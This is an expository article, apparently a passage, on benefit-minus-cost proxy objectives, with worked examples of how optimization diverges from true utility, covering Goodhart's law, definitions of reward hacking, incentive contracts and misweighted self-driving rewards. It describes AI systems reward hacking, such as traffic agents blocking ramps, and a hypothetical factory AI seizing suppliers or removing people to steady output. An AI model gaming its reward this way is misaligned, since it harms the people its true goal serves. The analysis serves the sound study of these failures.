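# Benefit-minus-cost proxy objectives and how optimization separates them from true utility

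## Measured benefit, measured cost and true utility

Many of the objectives that engineers give to machines have the same shape: something they want more of, minus a weight times something they want less of. In symbols,

U = B − λC

where B is the benefit term, C is the cost term, and the weight λ sets how many units of benefit count the same as one unit of cost. An optimizer, meaning any procedure that searches for options with a high score, then looks for whatever makes U large. U is a proxy objective. It stands in for what the designer wants, and it usually contains B and C because those are the things the designer could measure.

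Most of the examples come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives scores and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. A policy gives the probability that the program takes each action in each situation. A reward is the number that an action earns in a situation. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates both with a thermostat, whose policy might be to switch the heater on below 70 °F and off otherwise, and which earns reward by keeping the room near that temperature. Optimization pressure is how hard and how widely the optimizer searches for a high score, for instance how many training steps it takes or how many candidates it compares. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) quantify this pressure in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. In one of their two methods, they add a bonus of strength α for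 acting at random, which keeps the policy from only pursuing a high score. They define the pressure as e^(−α), which rises from 0 towards 1 as the bonus shrinks.

### Three objectives of this form

Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah*, a standard test for learning algorithms, simulates a two-dimensional robot that has to run to the right. Its reward at each step is its forward speed minus 0.1 times the sum of the squared torques at its six powered joints. Each torque command lies between −1 and 1, so the sum can reach 6 and the penalty 0.6. Full effort at every joint therefore cancels the reward for 0.6 metres per second of speed. The penalty discourages wasted effort, but squared torque is not energy, and a joint that holds still under load incurs the penalty while doing no mechanical work.

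On more realistic robots, both the cost term and its weight are hard to choose. In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted a 70-centimetre humanoid to walk using less energy. They could not measure its total consumption, because friction, heat loss and the inertia of the limbs are hard to determine, so they used motor power instead. They tried nine weights for it in an ordinary reward, between 0.001 and 0.1. Low weights saved no energy, high weights made the robot unstable and prone to fall, and none gave a satisfactory balance. Their own method removes energy from the reward and caps it. Weights also differ widely between machines. The reward tables in *Bridging the Gap* (2026), a paper on legged robots, list a weight of 0.0002 on squared joint torque for three four-legged models, and one of 0.00000015 on knee and ankle torque for a humanoid. Bigger machines need bigger torques,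 which may explain part of the difference, but engineers still find these weights largely by trial.

Reasoning models, the language models that write out their working before they answer, have a similar trade-off between correctness and length. Training usually rewards the answer alone. As *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out, a correct answer then earns the same after 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) as after 2,000, and models drift into writing thousands. The most direct and common fix is to subtract something for length. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) does so on questions where shorter reasoning is more accurate, with the reward

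y − L/L_max

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the length of the response and L_max is the longest that training allows. The implicit weight of 1 is about as large as it can safely be. A correct answer at full length scores 0, exactly level with a wrong answer of almost no length. With any higher weight, some wrong answers would beat some right ones. On questions where longer reasoning helps, the same method flips the sign and pays for length, so what counts as a cost on one question is a benefit on another. *SmartThinker* (2026) objects to fixed weights on related grounds: a constant λ imposes one trade-off between correctness and brevity on every question, however hard.

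The third case is training chatbots on human preferences. Developers ask people which of two answers is better, train a reward model to predict their judgements, and then optimize the chatbot against the reward model. Lambert describes this learned reward as a proxy for human preferences. The usual objective subtracts a penalty for drifting from the model that training started with. The penalty is measured by KL divergence, which grows as the two models' probabilities move apart. In *Lecture 10* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert writes this objective as a learned reward minus λ times the KL divergence, which has the same form as U = B − λC.

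This cost differs from energy or length because hardly anyone minds drift in itself, whereas people want robots to use less energy for its own sake, or at least to save the battery. Developers penalize drift because a reward model's scores become less reliable as the chatbot's answers move away from familiar ones, so the penalty stands in for damage that the benefit term doesn't measure. The penalty is no longer universal. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) still treats the penalized objective as standard but notes that some recent methods omit the penalty, and Lambert names GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two 2026 language models, among those trained without it. Lambert's explanation is that rewards from a checking program, such as a test of whether a sum is right, are much less prone to over-optimization than rewards from a learned model.

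### True utility and the gap

Let V stand for true utility, meaning how good an outcome is by the designer's full intentions. (The letters U and V follow Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an essay on optimizing imperfect measures.) It has the same benefit-minus-cost shape with one more term:

V = B∗ − λ∗C∗ − H

The stars mark true quantities: the benefit the designer actually cares about, the cost that actually falls on someone, and the rate at which the designer would really trade one for the other. H is the omitted cost, which covers every harm that matters to the designer and appears nowhere in U. As a rule nobody can compute V. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines its counterpart as the true but unobserved objective. Writing V down is useful all the same, because subtracting it from U gives every way in which the two can differ:

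U − V = (B − λC) − (B∗ − λ∗C∗ − H)

U − V = (B − B∗) − (λC − λ∗C∗) + H

The middle bracket mixes two different mistakes. Adding and subtracting λC∗ separates them:

λC − λ∗C∗ = λ(C − C∗) + (λ − λ∗)C∗

The gap can therefore arise in four places:

- Mismeasured benefit, B − B∗. A reward model may give high marks to an answer that looks careful and is wrong.
- Mismeasured cost, C − C∗. Huang and colleagues' motor power leaves out the energy that the robot loses as heat.
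- Wrong weight, λ − λ∗. Even with perfect meters, the designer may have set the price of a joule or a token too low or too high.
- Omitted cost, H. Half Cheetah's reward has no term for wear on the joints, which would matter to anyone who built the robot.

A positive gap means the proxy overstates how good the outcome is. This happens when the measured benefit is too high, or when the designer measures the cost too low or gives it too little weight. Errors of opposite sign can cancel, so a small gap doesn't prove that each part of the formula is right.

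A large gap can also be harmless. If U exceeded V by 1,000 for every option, both would still rank the options identically, so the optimizer would pick the right one. The optimizer can go wrong when the gap varies between options, especially when it grows in the direction the optimizer is moving.

### A drive to the airport

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, imagined an AI told to drive someone to the airport as fast as possible. The instructions leave out speed limits, traffic rules and the passengers' survival, which Armstrong called unstated objectives. The numerical version that follows illustrates this gap, using invented figures for fuel use and danger to keep the arithmetic simple.

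The trip is 60 km and the car travels at a steady v km/h. It takes 3600/v minutes, against 60 minutes at 60 km/h, so the benefit is the time saved:

B = 60 − 3600/v

Fuel for the trip, in litres, is C = 0.0006v². One litre counts the same as one minute, so λ = 1 and

U = 60 − 3600/v − 0.0006v²

Suppose that the designer has measured time and fuel perfectly and has the weight right as well, so that B = B∗, C = C∗ and λ = λ∗. The only flaw is an omitted cost, the risk of a crash, which the designer would value in minutes at

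H = 4(v/100)⁴

Three of the four parts of the gap are now zero, and U − V = H at every speed.

| Speed (km/h) | Minutes saved, B | Litres of fuel, C | Proxy, U | Omitted risk, H | True utility, V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.0 | 2.2 | −2.2 | 0.5 | −2.7 |
| 80 | 15.0 | 3.8 | 11.2 | 1.6 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 24.0 | 6.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 | 14.0 |
| 106 | 26.0 | 6.7 | 19.3 | 5.0 | 14.2 |
| 120 | 30.0 | 8.6 | 21.4 | 8.3 | 13.1 |
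| 144 | 35.0 | 12.4 | 22.6 | 17.2 | 5.4 |
| 160 | 37.5 | 15.4 | 22.1 | 26.2 | −4.1 |

To find the speed that the optimizer picks, set the slope of U to zero:

3600/v² − 0.0012v = 0

This gives v³ = 3,000,000, or about 144 km/h. True utility there is about 5. The slope of V has one more term, from the risk:

3600/v² − 0.0012v − 16v³/10⁸ = 0

The solution is about 106 km/h, where true utility is about 14. Unlimited optimization of the proxy therefore leaves true utility nearly two thirds below its maximum.

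Up to 106 km/h, proxy and true utility rise together. A designer who tested the car only between 60 and 100 km/h would find that U and V rank the speeds in the same order, and an optimizer confined to that range would choose 100, which is almost ideal. The same formula becomes harmful when the search extends to higher speeds, because between 106 and 144 km/h the proxy gains about 3 points while true utility loses about 9. Continuing to raise the proxy after true utility has begun to fall is called overoptimization.

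The last increases in speed before U peaks lose the most true utility for each point of proxy gained. U is almost flat there, so the optimizer gains little, while H is steeper than at any lower speed. Slowing from 144 to 134 km/h would lower the proxy by 0.2 points and raise true utility by about 4 points.

### Goodhart's law and Russell's remark

Economists met this problem long before machine learning did. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart observed that a regularity in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997. Both are loose enough to cover several different things. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four:

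- **Regressional.** The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing a high proxy score partly means choosing high noise. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure.
- **Extremal.** The proxy tracks the goal in the range where people observed it and stops doing so at extreme values, as a wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limit.
- **Causal.** Someone acts on the measure in a way that breaks its link to the goal. A teacher who alters students' grades raises the grades and teaches nothing.
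- **Adversarial.** Other agents with aims of their own exploit the measure. The usual story, possibly apocryphal, is of a colonial bounty on dead cobras in India that led people to breed them.

An error can be classified both by these categories and by the four parts of the gap. The gap formula identifies where the error lies in the objective, while Manheim and Garrabrant describe how optimization pressure exposes it. The airport drive combines an omitted cost with the extremal variant, since the missing risk is minor at ordinary speeds and dominant at 144 km/h. A noisy fuel gauge would be a mismeasured cost of the regressional kind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), which draws on the same categories, cautions that stronger optimization need not reduce true performance, and that the effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

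The best-known statement about omitted costs is in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell considers a system that optimizes a function of n variables when the objective depends on only k of them. Such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and if people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad. The airport formula has only one control, speed, but a real car has many. Suppose the optimizer could also choose the distance to the vehicle in front. That distance is not in U, so if closing it saved one second, or a little fuel through reduced drag, the optimum would have the car almost touching the vehicle ahead.

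Russell's "often" matters. Armstrong, returning to the remark in *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, noted that it is not obviously true in general. It is likely to hold when the objective drives its own variables to unusual values, as "as fast as possible" does. An objective that asks only for an ordinary value looks much safer. Armstrong's example is a factory AI with the task of making 15 widgets, scored by −(w − 15)², where w is the number it makes. Yet the expected score works out as

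−Var(w) − (E[w] − 15)²

and the first term is the variance of output. In a world with breakdowns and late deliveries, the AI can keep raising its score after average output reaches 15 by making output steadier than any normal factory's, which might mean building spare capacity, taking over its suppliers or removing people who could interfere. The number of widgets stays ordinary, but the optimizer still has a reason to push the variance to an extreme.

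## Why a correlation seen in ordinary conditions is trusted, and what it shows

Designers who know that a proxy leaves something out still use it, usually with good reason. Armstrong gave two reasons why pursuing the objectives a designer has stated rarely harms the unstated ones in normal environments. First, some unstated objectives correlate with the stated ones. If the stated objective is that people's hearts keep beating and the unstated one is that they are alive and healthy, ordinary life supplies very few cases where one is met and the other is not. Second, some unstated objectives hardly vary. An AI could learn to drive from many trips to the airport, and because the driver never killed the passengers on any of them, an objective that ignored survival would have worked every time.

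Both reasons depend on the environment staying normal. Armstrong expected the correlation to weaken as optimization became more extreme and moved further from typical conditions.

### Small steps

For small changes there is a mathematical argument that makes no appeal to past experience. Suppose the optimizer can adjust several settings at once. The gradient of U, written ∇U, lists the slope of U with respect to each setting, and it points in the direction in which U rises fastest. If the optimizer moves a small distance in that direction, by ε∇U, true utility changes by approximately

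ΔV ≈ ε ∇U · ∇V = ε |∇U| |∇V| cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is positive for any angle below 90 degrees, so a small enough step that raises the proxy also raises true utility whenever the gradients form an acute angle. This is a weak requirement. At 80 degrees the proxy points almost sideways, yet the step still gains about 17% of what an equally long step straight towards higher V would gain.

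The guarantee covers one small step, and the angle between the gradients can change over further steps. In the airport drive, speed is the only setting, so the gradients are slopes with either the same sign or opposite signs. At 60 km/h, an extra km/h adds 0.93 to the proxy and 0.89 to true utility. At 100 km/h, it adds 0.24 to the proxy and 0.08 to true utility. Between 106 and 144 km/h, the two slopes have opposite signs.

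True utility can also start to fall when neither gradient changes. Karwowski and colleagues represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, giving later steps less weight. The total reward is then a weighted sum of those frequencies, so its gradient is the same everywhere. If the angle between the proxy and true gradients is acute and the optimizer starts away from the limits of what is possible, true reward is certain to rise at first. When the optimizer reaches a limit, it can no longer continue straight, so it moves along the boundary in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower true reward.

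A small invented example shows the mechanism. A courier firm can adjust two settings between 0 and 1: x is the share of its vans on the road, and y is how hard it presses its drivers. The proxy counts deliveries, and true utility also counts the harm to drivers:

U = 2x + y

V = 2x − y

The gradients, (2, 1) and (2, −1), are about 53 degrees apart. Starting from x = y = 0.2, the optimizer raises x twice as fast as y because that is the steepest way up.

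| Stage | x | y | Proxy, U | True utility, V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| All vans in use | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

While there are spare vans, the good done by x outweighs the harm done by y. Once they run out, the only way to raise the proxy is to push the drivers harder.

Karwowski and colleagues looked for such reversals in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated worlds. They blended pairs of randomly drawn rewards to make proxies at various distances from the true reward. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. Because the rewards were random, we can infer little from this figure about how often a designer's own proxy would lead to a reversal. It does show that an initial rise in true reward is poor evidence about the end of the run. They also explain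 why reversals are less likely when the angle between the proxy and the true reward is small.

### Correlation under a base policy

A designer can seldom measure the gradient of true utility. It is easier to judge a sample of ordinary outcomes by hand and see whether the better ones also score higher on the proxy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, built a definition on this kind of agreement. They start from a base policy, which is the ordinary behaviour under which someone designed or checked the proxy, and consider the situations it meets and the actions it takes there. A proxy is r-correlated with the true reward if

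r = E[ (U − μ_U)/σ_U × (V − μ_V)/σ_V ] > 0

E is the average over those situations and actions, weighted by how often each occurs under the base policy. The μs are the average proxy and true rewards under that policy, and the σs are their standard deviations, which measure the typical distance from the average. Each bracket gives how far an outcome is above or below average, and r is positive if outcomes that are above average on one measure tend to be above average on the other. r is the ordinary correlation coefficient, with a maximum of 1.

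They base the definition on a claim about how people write rewards. Designers, they argue, usually picture a distribution of behaviour and choose a reward that captures the goal under it. In one of their examples, a few self-driving cars in a traffic simulator help to regulate a larger number of human drivers. The true goal is to minimize everyone's total commuting time, and a designer might reasonably reward average vehicle speed, because with typical human driving, faster traffic means shorter commutes. The definition also fits learned rewards, because a reward model that has learned well should give scores that correlate with quality on answers like those it was trained on.

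Reward hacking, loosely, is scoring well on the proxy through behaviour that does badly on true utility. Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a precise definition that excludes two kinds of case. The first is getting terrible results from an objective that was never a reasonable proxy, such as the exact opposite of the true reward. Requiring a positive r excludes this case. The second is a mediocre outcome, which shouldn't automatically count as hacking, so the definition needs a threshold. They again use the base policy, because a designer whose optimized policy earns less true reward than that might as well have kept the base policy. Reward hacking therefore occurs when a policy optimized for a correlated proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does.

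In the traffic simulator, self-driving cars optimized for average speed blocked the on-ramps. Cars already on the highway then moved freely, which raised the average speed, while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. This outcome is far worse than ordinary human driving, so it counts as reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in all five environments they tested: the proxy was correlated with true utility, but optimizing it led to worse results than the base policy.

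The threshold distinguishes reward hacking from overoptimization. Suppose that ordinary drivers in the airport example choose speeds spread evenly between 60 and 100 km/h. Their average true utility is about 8.3. True utility starts to fall at 106 km/h but doesn't drop below 8.3 until about 137 km/h, so an optimizer that stopped at 130 km/h would have overoptimized without hacking the reward. The proxy's optimum, 144 km/h, counts as hacking because it gives a true utility of about 5.4, which is below the ordinary drivers' average.

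The verdict therefore depends on the choice of base policy. If ordinary drivers kept close to 100 km/h, their average would be about 14, and driving at 130 km/h would also count as hacking. If they drove at close to 60 km/h, even 144 km/h would count as an improvement. The definition is most useful when the status quo is obvious, such as human driving or the chatbot before optimization.

### What the correlation leaves open

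For speeds spread evenly between 60 and 100 km/h, the car's proxy and true utility have a correlation of about 0.997, which few real measures match. Between 106 and 144 km/h, the correlation between the same two formulas is about −0.87. We can't predict the second correlation from the first, because r is an average over what the base policy does, and these drivers never exceed 100 km/h.

Occasional trips at dangerous speeds do little to expose the problem. If one trip in a thousand were at 160 km/h, where true utility is −4.1, the correlation would still be about 0.99. A designer who checked 100 trips by hand would have roughly a 90% chance of seeing none at that speed.

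Laidlaw and colleagues count this freedom as an advantage, since a definition that forbade large disagreements in rare states would exclude many real proxies. But it also means that the correlation alone gives no protection in those states. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) asked how bad the true reward could be, given the proxy and its correlation with the true reward under the base policy. The correlation doesn't constrain the true reward for actions that the base policy never takes, so that reward can be arbitrarily bad without affecting r.

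A cost that never varied is invisible for a different reason. The formula subtracts the average from each value before comparing them. If every ordinary trip carries the same hidden cost of 0.5, V and its average both fall by 0.5, and r is the same as if the cost didn't exist. This is Armstrong's second kind of unstated objective. Collecting more ordinary trips wouldn't reveal it. Armstrong noted that an AI trying to infer people's goals from examples has the same difficulty. If the examples include no fatal crashes and no cases of someone slowing down to avoid one, the AI can't learn that keeping the passengers alive matters. Armstrong suggested asking people about candidate objectives and, better, collecting examples from very different environments.

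A uniform limit on the error would be much more informative than a correlation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* gives a short proof. Suppose that U and V differ by at most ε for every available option. Then

V(best) ≤ U(best) + ε ≤ U(chosen) + ε ≤ V(chosen) + 2ε

where "best" is the option with the highest true utility and "chosen" is the one with the highest proxy score. The middle step holds because no option scores higher on the proxy than the chosen one. So the optimizer loses at most 2ε, however hard it searches.

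The difficulty is that the limit on the gap must hold for every available option. Between 60 and 100 km/h, the car's gap is never more than 4. A designer who assumed that this limit held at all speeds would expect to lose no more than 8 points, but the gap at 144 km/h is 17 and the actual loss is about 9. Laidlaw and colleagues considered and rejected definitions that cap the gap in this way, because in many realistic cases of reward hacking the proxy is wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

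### Moving together and being moved together

A correlation can also fail within the ordinary range of options, because it describes outcomes observed together, while an optimizer acts to change one of them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* distinguishes between a correlation among observed outcomes and the expected consequences of adopting a policy. In the traffic example, light traffic both raises speeds and shortens commutes, which probably accounts for much of the correlation. Blocking a ramp raises the average speed without reducing overall traffic.

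Economists worked this out for employees' pay. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, studied contracts that reward an employee for something other than what the employer wants. Such contracts generally fail to give ideal incentives, even when the employee doesn't mind risk, and their efficiency depends on how the measure relates to the employer's objective. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, explains the relationship with a simple model. An employee chooses how much effort to put into two tasks, a₁ and a₂. True value and the performance measure are

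V = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + noise

U = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ + other noise

The employee receives a bonus b for each unit of U, and effort costs ½a₁² + ½a₂². (In this model V is value before subtracting that cost.) Weighing the bonus against the effort, the employee chooses a₁ = bg₁ and a₂ = bg₂. The amounts of effort follow the measure, and f, which describes what the employer wants, has no influence on them. The total gain, expected value minus the cost of effort, is

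b(f · g) − ½b²|g|²

which is largest when b = (|f|/|g|) cos θ, with θ now the angle between f and g. These two vectors are the gradients of true value and of the measure, so this is the same angle as in the argument about small steps. An acute angle again means that weak incentives help. What the model adds is a best strength for the incentive, which falls as the angle widens.

Suppose only the first task matters, f = (1, 0), while the measure counts both equally, g = (1, 1). The gain is then b − b². It peaks at 0.25 when b is 0.5, falls to zero when b is 1, and is negative beyond that, because the employee is working hard at the useless task. A perfect measure would allow a gain of 0.5. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) shows that for an employee who is indifferent to risk, the best achievable share of the ideal gain is cos²θ, which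 here is one half.

The noise terms don't appear in these results, but they can dominate the correlation. Gibbons's example is a division's earnings and the firm's stock price. The business cycle moves both, so they may correlate strongly, but earnings reflect only short-run actions, and paying managers for earnings encourages them to neglect the long run. In an extreme case with invented numbers, one kind of effort affects only the measure and another affects only true value. Each varies independently with a variance of 1, and a shared shock with a variance of 100 affects both the measure and true value. Their correlation is 100/101, or about 0.99, but a bonus on the measure would not raise true value.

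A measure can also provide the right incentives despite a weak correlation with value. If the measure and value depend on exactly the same effort but each has independent noise of variance 100, their correlation is about 0.01. A bonus based on that measure would still give a risk-neutral employee exactly the right incentives. Gibbons concludes that a measure is valuable if it induces valuable actions, whatever its correlation with value. Noise does matter to employees who dislike risk, which is why Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by its distortion and risk separately.

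Real pay schemes have failed in this way. Gibbons recounts that Sears, the American retailer, paid its car mechanics according to the profits from repairs customers authorized. If mechanics were honest, more authorized repairs would mean more cars properly fixed. Mechanics discovered they could get authorizations by misleading customers, and Sears abolished the scheme in 1992.

Whether a flawed proxy does much damage depends partly on which actions are easy for whoever is optimizing it, as well as on the angle between the two formulas. Budde points out that the cosine rule assumes that all tasks are equally costly and that effort on one doesn't affect the cost of another. In Budde's example, f and g are again (1, 0) and (1, 1), but each task makes the other easier, and the achievable share of the ideal gain rises from one half to three quarters. If each task made the other harder to the same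 degree, Budde's formula would give one quarter. A designer who has compared only the formulas, or only past scores, doesn't know which actions are easy for the optimizer.

### Proxies that can never be hacked

A cautious designer might want a proxy that cannot go wrong, whatever actions the optimizer takes. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy raises the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. A proxy is therefore hackable if the two rewards rank even one pair of policies in opposite order, even if no optimizer would ever move from one policy to the other.

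Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom never reverses the owner's ranking of two choices of rooms, but it can if the robot may also act at random. A robot that cleans the attic with probability one half, and otherwise cleans nothing, earns 0.5 on average on both measures. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 in true utility, so the proxy ranks it lower even though the owner would prefer it.

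Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens. Once an agent may choose among all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and ranks nothing. The proof is simplest for an agent that can toss a weighted coin at the start and stick with the result:

1. If the two measures never disagree, some policy is best on both and some policy is worst on both. Let the agent follow the best one with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. Both scores rise steadily with λ.
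2. Any other policy has the same proxy score as one of these mixtures, with λ = α, and the same true score as another, with λ = β.
3. If α and β differed, the mixture halfway between them would beat that policy on one measure and lose to it on the other. That is a disagreement, so α must equal β.
4. Since this holds for every policy, both measures put all policies in the same order.

The result still holds if we consider only policies that score nearly the maximum, or only policies with almost no randomness.

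Even the car's proxy fails within its safe range, where it ranks every steady speed correctly. A driver who tosses a coin each day to choose between 60 and 100 km/h gets a higher average proxy score than one who always drives at 73 (7.9 versus 7.5), but a lower average true utility (5.7 versus 6.4).

Laidlaw and colleagues object that such a definition is far too restrictive. If the only useful unhackable proxy is the true reward up to a change of scale, the definition cannot separate sensible proxies from foolish ones, and nearly every proxy designers use fails it. Average speed is a sensible thing to reward in traffic, and a good definition should classify it as sensible as well as account for what went wrong. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts Laidlaw and colleagues' definition and likewise describes it as less strict.

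Skalse and colleagues concede much of this, calling their own definition "arguably too strict", mainly because it treats both directions of disagreement between the proxy and true utility alike. A robot learning to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change instead, which would score badly on the proxy but very well on true utility. That possibility makes the proxy hackable under their definition, but it is no reason to worry about using the proxy to train the robot. They also stress that a hackable proxy need not be hacked in practice.

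Their theorem has an exception that matters for design. For any finite set of policies that differ in what they do, there is a useful proxy that is unhackable even though it doesn't rank all the policies as the true reward does. Rewarding only the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot must pick a definite set of rooms, but unsafe if it may randomize. Whether a reward is safe therefore depends on which policies the robot is allowed to use.

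## What a wrong weight on the cost term does

The weight on the cost term determines how far the optimizer goes, and so how much damage the proxy's other flaws can do. A wrong weight still looks like the easiest flaw to repair, because the designer has chosen the right things to measure and only needs to change one number.

### Where the optimizer stops

Suppose that the optimizer controls a single setting x, and that raising x increases both the measured benefit and the measured cost. The proxy B − λC peaks where its slope is zero:

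B′(x) − λC′(x) = 0

B′(x)/C′(x) = λ

The primes mark slopes, so B′/C′ is the benefit gained per extra unit of cost. If returns diminish, this ratio falls as x rises, and the optimizer raises x until the ratio reaches λ. A lower weight λ makes it continue to a higher x, where each extra unit of cost adds less benefit.

In the airport drive, the ratio is 3,000,000/v³ minutes per litre. At 60 km/h an extra litre of fuel saves about 14 minutes, and at 144 km/h it saves one. Setting the ratio equal to λ gives the speed that the optimizer picks:

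v = (3,000,000/λ)^(1/3)

The table varies λ in the proxy but leaves true utility unchanged. The designer still values a litre at one minute and cares about the crash risk that the proxy omits.

| Weight, λ | Speed (km/h) | Minutes saved, B | Litres of fuel, C | True utility, V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 229 | 44 | 31 | −97 |
| 0.5 | 182 | 40 | 20 | −23 |
| 1 | 144 | 35 | 12 | 5 |
| 2 | 114 | 29 | 8 | 14 |
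| 2.5 | 106 | 26 | 7 | 14 |
| 4 | 91 | 20 | 5 | 13 |
| 8 | 72 | 10 | 3 | 6 |

Setting the cost term to a quarter of its right weight makes the car drive at 229 km/h, where true utility is about −97. Time and fuel alone would leave a positive balance of about 13, but crash risk, which the proxy omits, subtracts 110.

Doubling the weight has a surprising effect. The car slows to about 114 km/h and true utility rises to 13.8, close to the best possible value of 14.2. Even a weight eight times too high gives a slightly better result than the correct one. Fuel use and danger both rise with speed, so overcharging for fuel also restrains the danger. Setting the slope of V to zero shows how large the overcharge should be:

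λ = λ∗ + H′/C′

The last term is the extra danger that comes with each extra litre. At the ideal speed of 106 km/h it is about 1.5, so the best weight is 2.5. A designer who adjusted λ until the car drove sensibly might settle near 2.5 without realizing that most of that weight accounted for danger. If a colleague later tried to correct the weight by setting it to the real price of fuel, the car would speed up to 144 km/h.

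The accidental protection lasts only while fuel use and danger rise together. If the car could also save fuel by tailgating, a higher weight on fuel would make tailgating more attractive.

Raising λ can never increase the measured cost of the best option, whatever the shapes of B and C. Let option 1 be the best at weight λ₁ and option 2 the best at a higher weight λ₂. Each beats the other at its own weight:

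B₁ − λ₁C₁ ≥ B₂ − λ₁C₂

B₂ − λ₂C₂ ≥ B₁ − λ₂C₁

Adding the two lines and cancelling gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(C₁ − C₂) ≥ 0, so C₂ cannot exceed C₁.

This proof assumes that the optimizer finds the best option, but training often doesn't find it. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on language models trained to write process models, which are formal descriptions of workflows. The reward combined scores for syntactic quality (following the notation's rules), semantic quality (matching the described process) and pragmatic quality (being easy to understand). Putting extra weight on semantic quality lowered semantic quality by 0.019 and raised pragmatic quality by 0.038. The paper attributes this to training drifting towards simpler outputs regardless of the weights. A designer who raises a weight and sees no improvement therefore can't conclude that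 the weight was already high enough.

### Crashes that cost too little

Published rewards for self-driving cars contain some very low weights. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) surveyed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train driving programs. They reconstructed ten of the rewards in detail, often by writing to the researchers. For nine of these, they could estimate the total reward for three outcomes: a trip that reaches its destination, a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and a car that never leaves its parking space.

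Most people would rather leave a car parked than send it to a certain crash. Seven of the nine reward functions give the crash a higher score. One of them comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It adds 1 for each metre of progress and, as Knox and colleagues describe it, deducts 0.00002 when a collision does the maximum damage. That deduction equals the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. Driving half a kilometre and then crashing scores about 501, compared with 0 for staying parked, even though the crash ends the trip and the car loses the reward for the remaining distance.

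The other two rewards rank parking above crashing, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk they would accept. If G is the total reward for an outcome, there is some probability of success p at which driving and staying parked score the same:

G(parked) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash)

One of the two rewards is for crossing an intersection. The car gains 1 for getting across, and loses 10 for a collision and 0.01 for each fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues estimate that a successful crossing earns 0.8, a crash −10.1, and waiting until time runs out −1. So

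p = (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1) ≈ 0.835

Under the more lenient of the two rewards, a car that crashed every 0.11 km would score as well as one that stayed put. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so that is about five successful crossings per crash. Under the stricter reward, the car would have to average 1.02 km per crash to match the stationary one.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often drunk 16- and 17-year-old Americans crash. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often would be acceptable. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The estimates also involve many assumptions about speeds and route lengths, but a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error.

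These rewards were not necessarily careless choices. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car learned to drive acceptably. Tuning of this kind shows how one learning program behaves in one simulator after a certain amount of training. It doesn't show what crash rate the reward would accept from a more capable optimizer. The indifference calculation does, and it needs no training run. (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt took the experimental route and trained agents on deliberately misweighted rewards.)

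Knox and colleagues also suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the designer doesn't have to invent a weight for each one. Governments already do this for some outcomes that have no market price. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation set the value of a statistical life, which it uses to price small reductions in the risk of death, at $11.6 million.

### Penalties that make inaction the best choice

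The obvious correction is to penalize crashes much more heavily. By the same arithmetic, the collision penalty in the intersection reward would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000 just to require driving as safe as a drunk teenager's.

A car that is still learning could never meet that standard. Even with a penalty of 10, staying put scores higher for any car that crashes on more than 16.5% of its crossings. A beginner that crashed one time in five would average about −1.4 by driving and −1 by waiting. It would learn to wait, and so wouldn't get the practice it needs to drive more safely. A penalty of 10 is therefore too high for a beginner, even though it is far too low for a finished car. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with either a competent driving program or a low penalty that is raised to its true value as the car improves.

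Language models face a similar choice when they can decline to answer. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −k and no answer scores 0. If the probability of being right is p, answering has a positive expected score only when

p − k(1 − p) > 0

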